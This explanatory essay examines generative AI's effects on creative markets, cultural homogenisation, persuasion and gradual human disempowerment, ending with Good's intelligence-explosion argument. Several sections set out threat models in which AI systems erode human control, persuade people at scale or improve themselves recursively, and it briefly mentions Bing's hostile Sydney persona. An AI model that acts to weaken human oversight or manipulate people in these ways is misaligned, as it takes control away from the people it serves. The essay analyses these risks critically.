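The largest payment to authors has come from a lawsuit against Anthropic. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, meaning a use that doesn't need the owner's permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. For many authors this is a useful sum, though they often share it with their publishers. But it only compensates them for past copying. The machine is still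 just as cheap and as good, so the settlement doesn't raise what creative workers can charge when competing with it.

A different argument, known as market dilution, is that a model can harm the market for original works by filling it with new works of the same kind, even if none of them copies anything. US courts deciding whether a use is fair have to consider its effect on the market for the original, which normally means asking whether people will buy the copy instead. The Copyright Office supported the market dilution argument in a May 2025 report. Alsup rejected it in June, comparing the complaint from the authors in his case to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Two days later another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, wrote that the argument would often succeed, but he ruled for Meta because the authors suing Meta had offered almost no evidence of such harm. Neither ruling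 binds other courts.

If the argument prevails, the kind of evidence Goldberg and Lam collected could become important in court. The Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Goldberg as saying that a central question in The New York Times' lawsuit is whether AI output substitutes for the human work the AI learned from. An author suing over a particular book would still have to show harm to the market for that book, which is harder than showing that a whole market changed.

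Creative workers might not regain bargaining power even if developers had to pay for every work they train on. Suppose this doubled the cost of the machine's cover from 20 to 40. The publisher would then pay the illustrator at most 340. Even a large total bill for licences would add very little to the cost of each picture, because one model produces an enormous number of them. Licences would give creative workers a new source of income, which some would welcome, but the amount would depend on negotiations with the developers. That is fairly close to the dependence Brynjolfsson described. Authors would have more power if they could refuse to license their work, although a developer can usually manage without any one of them.

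Screenwriters restricted the use of AI more directly. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't treat AI as a writer or use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to, and it must tell them when it gives them AI-generated material. A similar rule in the cover example would forbid the publisher to fall back on the 700 cover but still let the illustrator use the tool. Her ceiling would then be 1,400. The contract lasted three years, so the writers had to negotiate again in 2026, when AI was much better and studios had more to gain from using it.

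Few other creative workers could copy what the screenwriters did. One union covers nearly all writing for the big American studios, and those studios couldn't easily hire elsewhere during the strike. Illustrators and translators mostly work alone, for thousands of clients in many countries. In the United States, freelancers who set their rates together also risk breaking antitrust law, which treats them as competing businesses.

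## Do machine-made works make culture more uniform?

A publisher that buys a machine-made cover has little reason to ask how many other publishers are using a very similar picture. Readers might mind, but each sees only a few covers at a time. Works across a whole group of makers can therefore become less varied, which is called homogenisation, even if every work improves and everyone involved is pleased with it.

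### Ten writers, five plots

Suppose ten writers each have a different plot, and readers rate every plot 5. Six then use the same model for help and all get the same new plot, which readers rate 7 when they see it on its own. The average rating rises from 5 to (6 × 7 + 4 × 5)/10 = 6.2, but the number of distinct plots falls from ten to five.

Each of the six was right to switch, since 7 is better than 5, and a seventh writer would have the same reason to follow. But people who read several of the stories are worse off. Someone who picks two at random now has a one in three chance of reading the same plot twice. If readers get tired of that plot, its rating will drop and some of the writers will look for another, so the problem may partly correct itself. But readers of different magazines may never find out that they are reading the same story.

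Counting plots also understates the loss of variety, because most of the stories now share one plot. Researchers sometimes use the effective number of plots instead, which is how many equally common plots would give the same variety. The formula is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each plot's share of the stories. The effective number is 10 for the original stories and 3.4 after the six writers switch.

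### Why models give many people the same idea

A language model writes a story by repeatedly choosing likely next words, so its stories tend to be similar when the request is the same. Random sampling adds variety, but it may vary the wording more than the plot.

Training on human ratings probably narrows the range further. Suppose 60% of raters prefer that two lovers reunite at the end of a story, and 40% prefer that they part. A model that matched these proportions would part the lovers in 40% of its stories, but a model trained only to please as many raters as possible would always reunite them. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the real effect is less extreme. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study which found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made models' vocabulary more varied but their sentence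 structures and meanings less varied.

Developers often use automated raters instead of people to judge a model's answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that automated raters agreed with people least when people thought the answers were about equally good or disagreed about them. Some of this is unavoidable, because equally good answers give raters less of a difference to agree on. But an automated rater that prefers one of several equally good answers can teach a model to drop the others.

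Finally, many people use the same few models. Human editors have favourite plots too, but each of them advises only a few writers.

### Eight sentences about the open seas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on homogenisation. In it, 293 people in the UK wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

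Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty than stories by unaided writers, and 9% higher on usefulness, which meant roughly whether the story suited its audience and could become a book. Writers who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task beforehand gained the most, and high scorers gained almost nothing.

To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser represented each story by a vector and compared it with the average vector of the other stories in its group. The score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the two, so more similar stories score higher. Access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the others by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Even so, a reader might not notice a difference of less than one point.

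The design may also have exaggerated the effect. Every request for an idea about the sea sent GPT-4 the same sentence, with no information about the writer. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the experiment with plots from ten AI personas and suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same set-up. On the other hand, Doshi and Hauser's experiment may have understated the effect because writers couldn't paste the machine's text into their stories, which people can do outside an experiment.

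How people and AI divide the work seems to matter a lot. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) found that stories became more alike in genre when AI took over the ideas and outlines, but not measurably so when people still helped with them. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's product ideas became more varied after a model asked them questions.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from 28 studies. People with AI help produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity result rests on only six measurements. Similarity scores also tend to vary little from one work to the next, so a large difference in standard deviations can correspond to a small difference in the works.

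### Desk organisers for everyone

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the variety of students' and GPT-4's ideas for products that cost under $50 and would appeal to college students. The researchers scored each set of ideas at one minus the average similarity between pairs, so a higher score means more variety. The students' ideas scored 0.77, and those from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.59. Most of the gap remained when a model rewrote all the ideas in one style, so wording doesn't explain most of it. The researchers also reanalysed data from three earlier studies and found less variety in the AI ideas in all three.

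Most later models did better, and the best came close to the students. OpenAI's o3-mini did worst, at 0.50, because it kept proposing desk organisers. None of the models tested was released after February 2025.

GPT-4o scored 0.68 when it listed many ideas in one conversation, but only 0.45 when the researchers started a new conversation for every idea, presumably because its earlier suggestions were no longer in the conversation. This result, which the researchers treat as a failed remedy, may be the most telling one for culture as a whole, because millions of people using a chatbot separately are in much the same position. However, it helps that people word their requests differently. The score rose to 0.76 when the researchers told the model to write for randomly invented people, such as a nursing student who works night shifts.

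Not all of the missing variety was valuable. The further a student's idea was from anything the model had suggested, the less people wanted to buy the product. The students and the model produced the same number of ideas that were both unusual and attractive. But a company looking for a new product needs only one excellent idea, and it may be of a kind the model rarely produces.

### Is time a river?

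When Terwiesch and colleagues pooled ideas from four companies' models, the ideas were almost as varied as the students'. Pooling would help less if different models also produced the same ideas, as Jiang and colleagues claim. Jiang's team gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Alibaba models gave identical ones.

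In the study's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Their answers appeared to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is about 0.11. But any two sensible answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three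 times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

They also found that the two clusters described the metaphors poorly. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, 13.6% compared it to a weaver, and there were many rarer comparisons. Some answers offered several metaphors. The models still did not look very original, since the effective number of metaphors was 1.86 among answers with only one. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The newer models were about as repetitive as the older ones.

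Neither team knows how often people would choose the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. In comparisons on other tasks, people's work was mostly more varied than models' work. Mikeda cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as an essay by GPT-4.

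### Asking for something different

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be less predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five increased the measured variety. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that prompts made single ideas more novel, but that the models' ideas as a group still resembled one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

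Asking a model for bolder ideas can reduce their variety. Terwiesch and colleagues twice had a model make each of 100 product ideas bolder, and variety fell sharply because the model added a scent to many of the products.

Developers can also change how they train models. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave more weight in training to good stories that differed from other responses to the same prompt. They reported that a fairly small model became about as varied as a collection of human writing, with little loss of quality. This suggests models don't have to be so uniform. But each user judges the one answer they get, so developers may have little commercial reason to pay for variety that only shows up across thousands of users.

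People may restore some variety by changing what the machine gives them. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared stories produced over many rounds by networks of people, of AI systems, and of both. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first but became less so, and by the end the mixed networks' stories were the most varied.

### How much of what is new is machine-made?

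If few people read or hear machine-made works, their sameness matters less. Some of the best figures for music come from Deezer, which uses its own detection tool. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that Deezer received nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44% of all uploads. The share was 39% in January. In April 2025 it was 18%, or about 20,000 tracks a day, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*.

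By these figures, Deezer received about 91,000 other tracks a day in April 2025 and about 95,000 a year later. Machine-made tracks therefore seem to have added to the human ones without replacing them, although the other tracks may include some that people made partly with AI and some machine-made ones that the tool missed.

The new AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer flagged as many as 85% of those as fraudulent, meaning that somebody was probably using software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If the 85% figure applies throughout, genuine plays of AI tracks made up less than half a percent of all streams. Listeners can still encounter machine-made music elsewhere, such as in the background of a video.

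Text is harder to measure because so much of it is partly machine-made. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that about half of the new ones were mostly AI-generated by late 2024. The share then levelled off until the data ended in May 2025. Graphite also found that people wrote about 86% of the articles in Google's search results, so machine-made articles probably made up a much smaller share of what readers saw than of what was published. Liang and colleagues (2025) used the frequency of certain words across whole collections of text to estimate that, by late 2024, AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases. Detectors make mistakes, and all these figures are now well over a year old.

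### "Delve" in conversation

Models could also make culture more uniform by changing how people talk. Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed more than 700,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts, and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as *delve*, *meticulous* and *swift*, became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading out text that ChatGPT had helped to write. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They also found that words associated with AI became more common after 2022, while synonyms of those words showed no clear trend.

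This is fairly good evidence that people pick up habits from models, though some of the words may have been coming into fashion anyway. It is much weaker evidence that culture is becoming more uniform. People have always picked up words from books, films and one another, and someone who starts saying *delve* doesn't necessarily express a narrower range of ideas. A closer parallel to the ten writers is professional Go, where players came to rely on far fewer openings after they began to study with the same programs. Go players had a good reason to converge because some openings win more often, whereas writers have no single best novel to converge on.

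### Harris's sausages

The novelist Joanne Harris argues in *On why we write stories, and while we should reject gen-AI* that generative AI is destroying the variety of art. She compares it to a machine that turns scraps of meat into sausages, saying it takes artists' work, often without consent, and makes it all alike. In her view, art is unpredictable and businesses prefer what they can predict. She also argues that the systems erase voices from other cultures and classes because they learn largely from "a white, moneyed, privileged majority".

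The experiments support part of this. Models do return to the same ideas, and people who accept those ideas write stories that are somewhat more alike. But the measured effects on people's own stories are modest, and changing the prompt or the division of labour can reduce them. The experiments above also provide little evidence about whose voices disappear, because they measure how much works differ from one another, not where they come from. For example, a collection could lose every story set in a small town in Ghana without becoming less varied on average.

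One reply to Harris is that earlier mass media also standardised taste, and culture survived. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer complained in the 1940s that film, radio and magazines made everything alike. It is unclear whether they were right about the decades that followed. Serrà and colleagues (2012) found that the sounds and note patterns of Western popular music had become less varied since the 1950s, while Mauch and colleagues (2015) found no steady homogenisation in the American singles charts between 1960 and 2010. But radio mostly repeated songs that musicians had written separately, whereas a language model can influence what people write.

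Another reply is that cheap tools let more people make art. Harris anticipates this, saying that the printing press and the record player brought art to more people, while AI takes work away from artists. But AI can do both. In Goldberg and Lam's study of stock images, the variety of pictures on sale rose after AI images arrived, even though some human artists left. Someone who has a story to tell but can't write well may use AI to add something that nobody else would have. But if they also ask the AI for the story, they may end up with the same plot as other writers.

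Similarity scores may also miss what audiences care about. Two blues songs can share their chords and most of their subject matter, yet a listener may love only one of them. Scores can also make works look more varied than readers find them. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes how GPT-4 continued a short story by Kafka. Its endings count as new by measures based on wording, but human readers find them conventional and much alike, while Kafka's own ending is the unusual one. A better test would have people read dozens of stories, with and without AI help, and ask when the stories start to feel familiar. Doshi and Hauser's raters read six stories each, which is probably too few to show this effect.

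## Could people gradually lose influence over their culture and institutions?

People could lose control of their culture even if it stayed varied. Thousands of different programs might supply its stories, news and songs without anyone deciding what these collectively encourage people to believe or want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could slowly lose their influence over culture, the economy and the state, even if no AI system intended harm.

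### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large social systems serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people. A state that lets its population go hungry soon has fewer taxpayers and weaker soldiers, and companies sell very little if nobody earns enough to buy their products. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

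If machines become better or cheaper than people in most roles, the economy, culture and the state will depend on people less. People will also be less able to steer these systems deliberately, since a strike does little harm to an employer who can manage without the strikers. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. Because the systems affect one another, trouble in one tends to spread to the others. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

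Each step towards people losing influence can be a reasonable decision. A firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system is faster, and a rival that insists on human approval loses business. An army automates because its enemies are doing so. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will obey, and they may refuse to fire on people from their own towns. An automated force would remove that check, even if whoever ordered it only wanted to keep up with a neighbouring country.

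This argument extends the one about creative workers' bargaining power to nearly everyone, and it assumes much more about what machines will be able to do. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at deciding which ideas to pursue. If that weakness lasted, people would keep an important role. They could still lose a good deal of influence before machines replaced them completely.

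### Stories that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Recipes, songs, beliefs and fashions compete, and the ones people repeat survive. Until now, they could spread only through human minds, which has given people some protection. Useful ideas often spread because the communities that adopted them did well. Harmful ideas could spread too, but an idea that badly damaged the people who held it also made them less able to pass it on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-19th century and have only a handful today.

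Print and broadcasting changed how culture spread but didn't remove this dependence. AI can take part at every stage. It can compose a story, as Harari stresses, and can also recommend, summarise and translate it, and discuss it with readers.

Programs that repeat a harmful idea could make it spread when it would otherwise die out. Suppose 1,000 people hold such an idea, and each passes it on to 0.8 other people on average before giving it up. After ten rounds, only about 107 people hold it. Now suppose that programs also repeat the idea because it gets attention. The idea is no more convincing than before, but people hear it more often, so another 0.5 people adopt it for every holder. Each round is then 1.3 times the size of the last, and after ten rounds about 13,800 people hold the idea.

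Speed might make this worse. Kulveit and colleagues say that societies slowly develop "antibodies" against harmful culture. For example, people learned to distrust spam and worry about social media. Programs that test many versions of a message at once could find ones that exploit people's weaknesses faster than people learn to resist them.

The paper gives Sydney as its example of a pattern that machines reproduce easily. Sydney was an emotionally volatile and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, will adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, and developers now usually train their models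 to avoid it. The example is therefore better evidence that machines take part in cultural transmission than that they are taking it over.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder form of this loss to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture could likewise flourish while most of what people read, watch and hear comes from AI. In the extreme form, culture would mostly pass between AI systems, and an ideology hostile to people could survive even if it ruined every person who believed it.

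The extreme form is much more speculative. Programs exchanging stories that nobody reads would harm people only if the stories also changed what the programs bought, built or decided. In the milder form, people still act as a filter, though a weaker one, and its strength depends on how easily machines can persuade them.

### Debate champions against chatbots

The best evidence on this comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations between persuaders and 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a randomly assigned person or AI model arguing for it, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted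 with an AI model about a non-political topic.

Fifty-six of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Other persuaders were ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, or professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

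Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Those debaters made more factual claims afterwards but were not clearly more persuasive.

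The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It replied almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took roughly a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to about the same length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted a conversation's effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner's claims were false.

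In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The often quoted claim that AI was about three times as effective compares these two increases, not the total amounts donated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years.

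When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation.

The researchers paid participants for their attention, usually for 10 to 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, many would have left sooner. The study also didn't include face-to-face conversation, friends whom people already trust, or an opponent who argued back. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect, which is the most important question for a gradual loss of influence.

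The AI models in these experiments also argued for whatever the researchers told them to. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people can use AI to influence others than that AI itself is gaining influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the models, a developer could gain power by deciding which positions they will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

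### Asking a machine what to say

People can also give up influence without anyone trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants to save a local forest but is short of time, so they have an AI assistant write a comment to the authorities. If the comment misstates the person's view, they have taken part in a public decision without expressing what they value.

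Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Distorted beliefs were the most common problem, but severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users asked Claude, over dozens of exchanges, to write romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

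These rates mostly describe the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. The study also cannot establish whether the same people would have deferred just as much to a friend or a magazine. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users rated such cases more favorably than average. This is the most relevant result for gradual disempowerment, because developers use such ratings in training and could end up encouraging deference that nobody designed. Two of the study's four authors are from Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

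### States that live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), makes a closely related economic and political argument. They expect firms to stop hiring beginners, then to lay off more senior staff, and finally to run with hardly any employees. Powerful people and institutions would then have little incentive to invest in ordinary citizens. They compare this with countries rich in natural resources, whose governments can neglect their people because their money doesn't come from taxing people's work. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago makes the comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource.

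Kulveit and colleagues use the same analogy. A government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. It can also avoid taxing its citizens, who then have less reason to demand a say. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies mostly live fairly comfortably but have little power to change their governments. The analogy therefore better supports a warning that people could lose influence than a warning that they could become poor.

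Norway is the usual counterexample. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) notes that it puts its petroleum revenue into a public fund that invests for the long-term benefit of its people. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that countries with strong institutions could handle AI income well too. But Norway still needs its people as workers and taxpayers, so it doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared. Oil states also differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, and a commenter on *The intelligence curse: an essay series* rejects the standard account of the resource curse altogether.

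Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that augments people and answers to individual users, and they want democratic institutions strengthened before people lose their economic importance. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) calls the breakdown of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated economy a tail risk, unlikely but very serious. He thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

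### When the remedy moves the problem

A government could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues share Brynjolfsson's worry that this would leave people dependent, because the government would need its citizens less and would also control their livelihoods. Stronger public control of the media might similarly protect culture from manipulative machines but also give the state more power over what people think.

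In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people answer a worry about one system by relying on another. When they hear that workers may lose economic power, they say the state will redistribute wealth. When they hear that the state may stop responding to citizens, they appeal to democratic culture, and when culture looks vulnerable, they suggest an economic solution. Each answer is sensible on its own, but the economy, the state and culture would all be losing the same support at once.

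This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards would fail together, since institutions that influence one another can also correct one another. Companies can use their profits to weaken regulation, but voters can also elect a government that breaks up the companies. The outcome probably depends a lot on timing. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI systems belong to a foreign company that reinvests its profits there. Without taxes, the company ends up owning about 70% of the country's capital. A levy on its AI revenue reduces this to roughly half, and a tax on the profits leaving the country, with the proceeds paid to citizens, reduces it to about 40%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they illustrate why a tax may be easier to introduce before the company owns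 most of the economy.

### Would owners and voters lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed case against the argument. If people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are also people and can have AI invest for them. AI will produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume, and others will copy those whose choices turn out well. The leaders of governments and AI companies will presumably use AI to warn them if they are about to lose control. The critic therefore expects a small group of people to end up with power, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't reliably do what people want. The critic roughly estimates that everyone losing power to aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

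The point about ownership is strong, because *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why workers would lose income much better than it explains why machines would come to own things. But most people own little capital, and savings are a less secure source of influence when nobody can fall back on a job. The point about consumers is weaker, because culture shapes what people want. A company that supplies someone's entertainment from childhood has some influence over what they later buy.

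Kulveit also asks whose interests the machines would serve. A powerful model is unlikely to represent each citizen personally, because a company or a government will have built it. An AI system that serves a ministry may do little for the minister and even less for the public. People can also keep formal control after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. The British monarchy is an imperfect example of a loss that goes unnoticed, however, because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before Parliament secured its position.

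Even if the critic is right that a few people would keep control, most people would still lose their influence. That is a serious threat, though a different one from all humans losing control. Laws on ownership and competition would address it better than research on making AI obedient, since the machines might be obeying their owners.

The critic also argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control if the AI understands their interests and pursues them competently. People already get more of what they want by hiring a good lawyer than by arguing their own case. This seems right as long as clients roughly understand what the lawyer is doing and can switch to another. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent individual people in politics. These delegates could give more influence to citizens who have never had a lobbyist, if the citizens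 control them.

### Resistance, and the history of the vote

People may also see the danger coming and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Societies argue about new technologies, form movements and sometimes reverse course, often before the technology has had its full effect. He thinks fear of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval. The criticism is largely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation mainly to explain why they might fail.

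The screenwriters who won limits on AI in 2023 are a small example of successful resistance, and they won because the studios still needed them. If resistance depends on being needed, people have the most power to resist while machines are still fairly limited, which is also when the danger is easiest to doubt. That makes it harder to defend the critic's suggestion that people could wait and deal with problems as they emerge.

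Earlier automation gives some grounds for optimism. Britain extended the vote to many urban workers in 1867 and to many farm labourers in 1884, while machines were transforming its industries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states competing with one another needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. They say similar pressures later helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. On this account, industrialisation widened the franchise because factories still needed people, and machines that could operate without people might have the opposite effect.

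But usefulness can't be the whole explanation. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a long campaign, without needing them as soldiers. People who already have rights may also defend them effectively while producing very little, as pensioners do. People who lost their economic usefulness would therefore not necessarily lose power, but nobody knows how long votes and laws would hold up without the economic dependence that has always accompanied them.

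Audiences may resist by preferring work made by people. Deezer's figures are encouraging so far, since its many AI-generated tracks attract very little listening. This preference could keep many musicians in work, but it would do less to protect people's influence if it survived mainly in concerts and handmade books while machines supplied the news, advice and schoolbooks.

### Signs that it was happening

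For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of GDP goes to labour and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking who makes widely consumed works, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex laws become, how much AI helps write and apply them, and whether voting still changes policy.

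No single measure would be enough to show that people are losing influence. Labour's share of income could fall because more people live on investments, and a politician may use AI to draft a law that voters want. Comparing countries or public services that automated early with similar ones that didn't would provide better evidence. If the early adopters later paid less attention to complaints, elections and court rulings, while the others did not, that would support quite strongly the argument that automation reduces people's influence. If the early adopters became more responsive, that would count against it.

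The loss would also have to be hard to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a period in which people have little influence from a permanent loss, which they have no realistic way to reverse. Suppose a government has let AI decide who receives disability benefits, and voters elect an opposition that promises to return those decisions to people. If the new ministers can hire and train caseworkers within a few years, voters have kept their influence. But if nobody still understands the rules, and payments would stop without the AI, the ministers may have to keep using it.

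## Does the ability to invent make machines a danger to human survival?

Extinction is permanent, whereas voters who had handed too many decisions to machines might still win some of them back. Inventive machines would threaten human survival only if they came up with something that people could neither foresee nor stop in time. People who worry about this usually imagine machines inventing better machines, new weapons, or unexpected ways of reaching an ordinary goal.

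### The last invention

The worry about better machines goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly how today's models work.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

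Gizmodo calls this a simple and elegant proof. People often quote it without Good's final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He later became much more pessimistic. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

Good's argument isn't really a proof, because it is missing a step. A machine that is a better designer than any engineer will design a better machine than engineers would. It doesn't follow that the machine can design one better than itself. Nor does it follow that the next improvement will come as easily as the last, since researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Good's definition is also very demanding, since the machine has to surpass people at every kind of thinking.

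### How quickly the rounds would have to shrink

Good's argument depends on a premise about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months, and each later one takes a fraction *f* of the time of the one before. All the generations together take 12 + 12*f* + 12*f*² + … months, which equals 12/(1 − *f*) if *f* is less than 1.

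| *f* | Fifth round | Tenth round | All rounds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 weeks | 17 hours | 24 months |
| 0.9 | 8 months | 5 months | 120 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18 months | 28 months | no limit |

Infinitely many rounds fit into two years when *f* is 0.5, and into ten years when *f* is 0.9. At 0.9, people might not notice much at first, since the first round takes 12 months and the second takes 10.8. When *f* is 1, progress does not accelerate. If research gets harder faster than the machines get better at it, *f* is more than 1 and progress slows down, even though the machines are still improving themselves.

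No real process could follow the top row for long, because developers can't train and test a large model in 17 hours. If every round took at least a month, the first four would still take 22.5 months, but each later round would take one month. The pace would then stay at twelve generations of AI a year, which would be alarming but far from unlimited.

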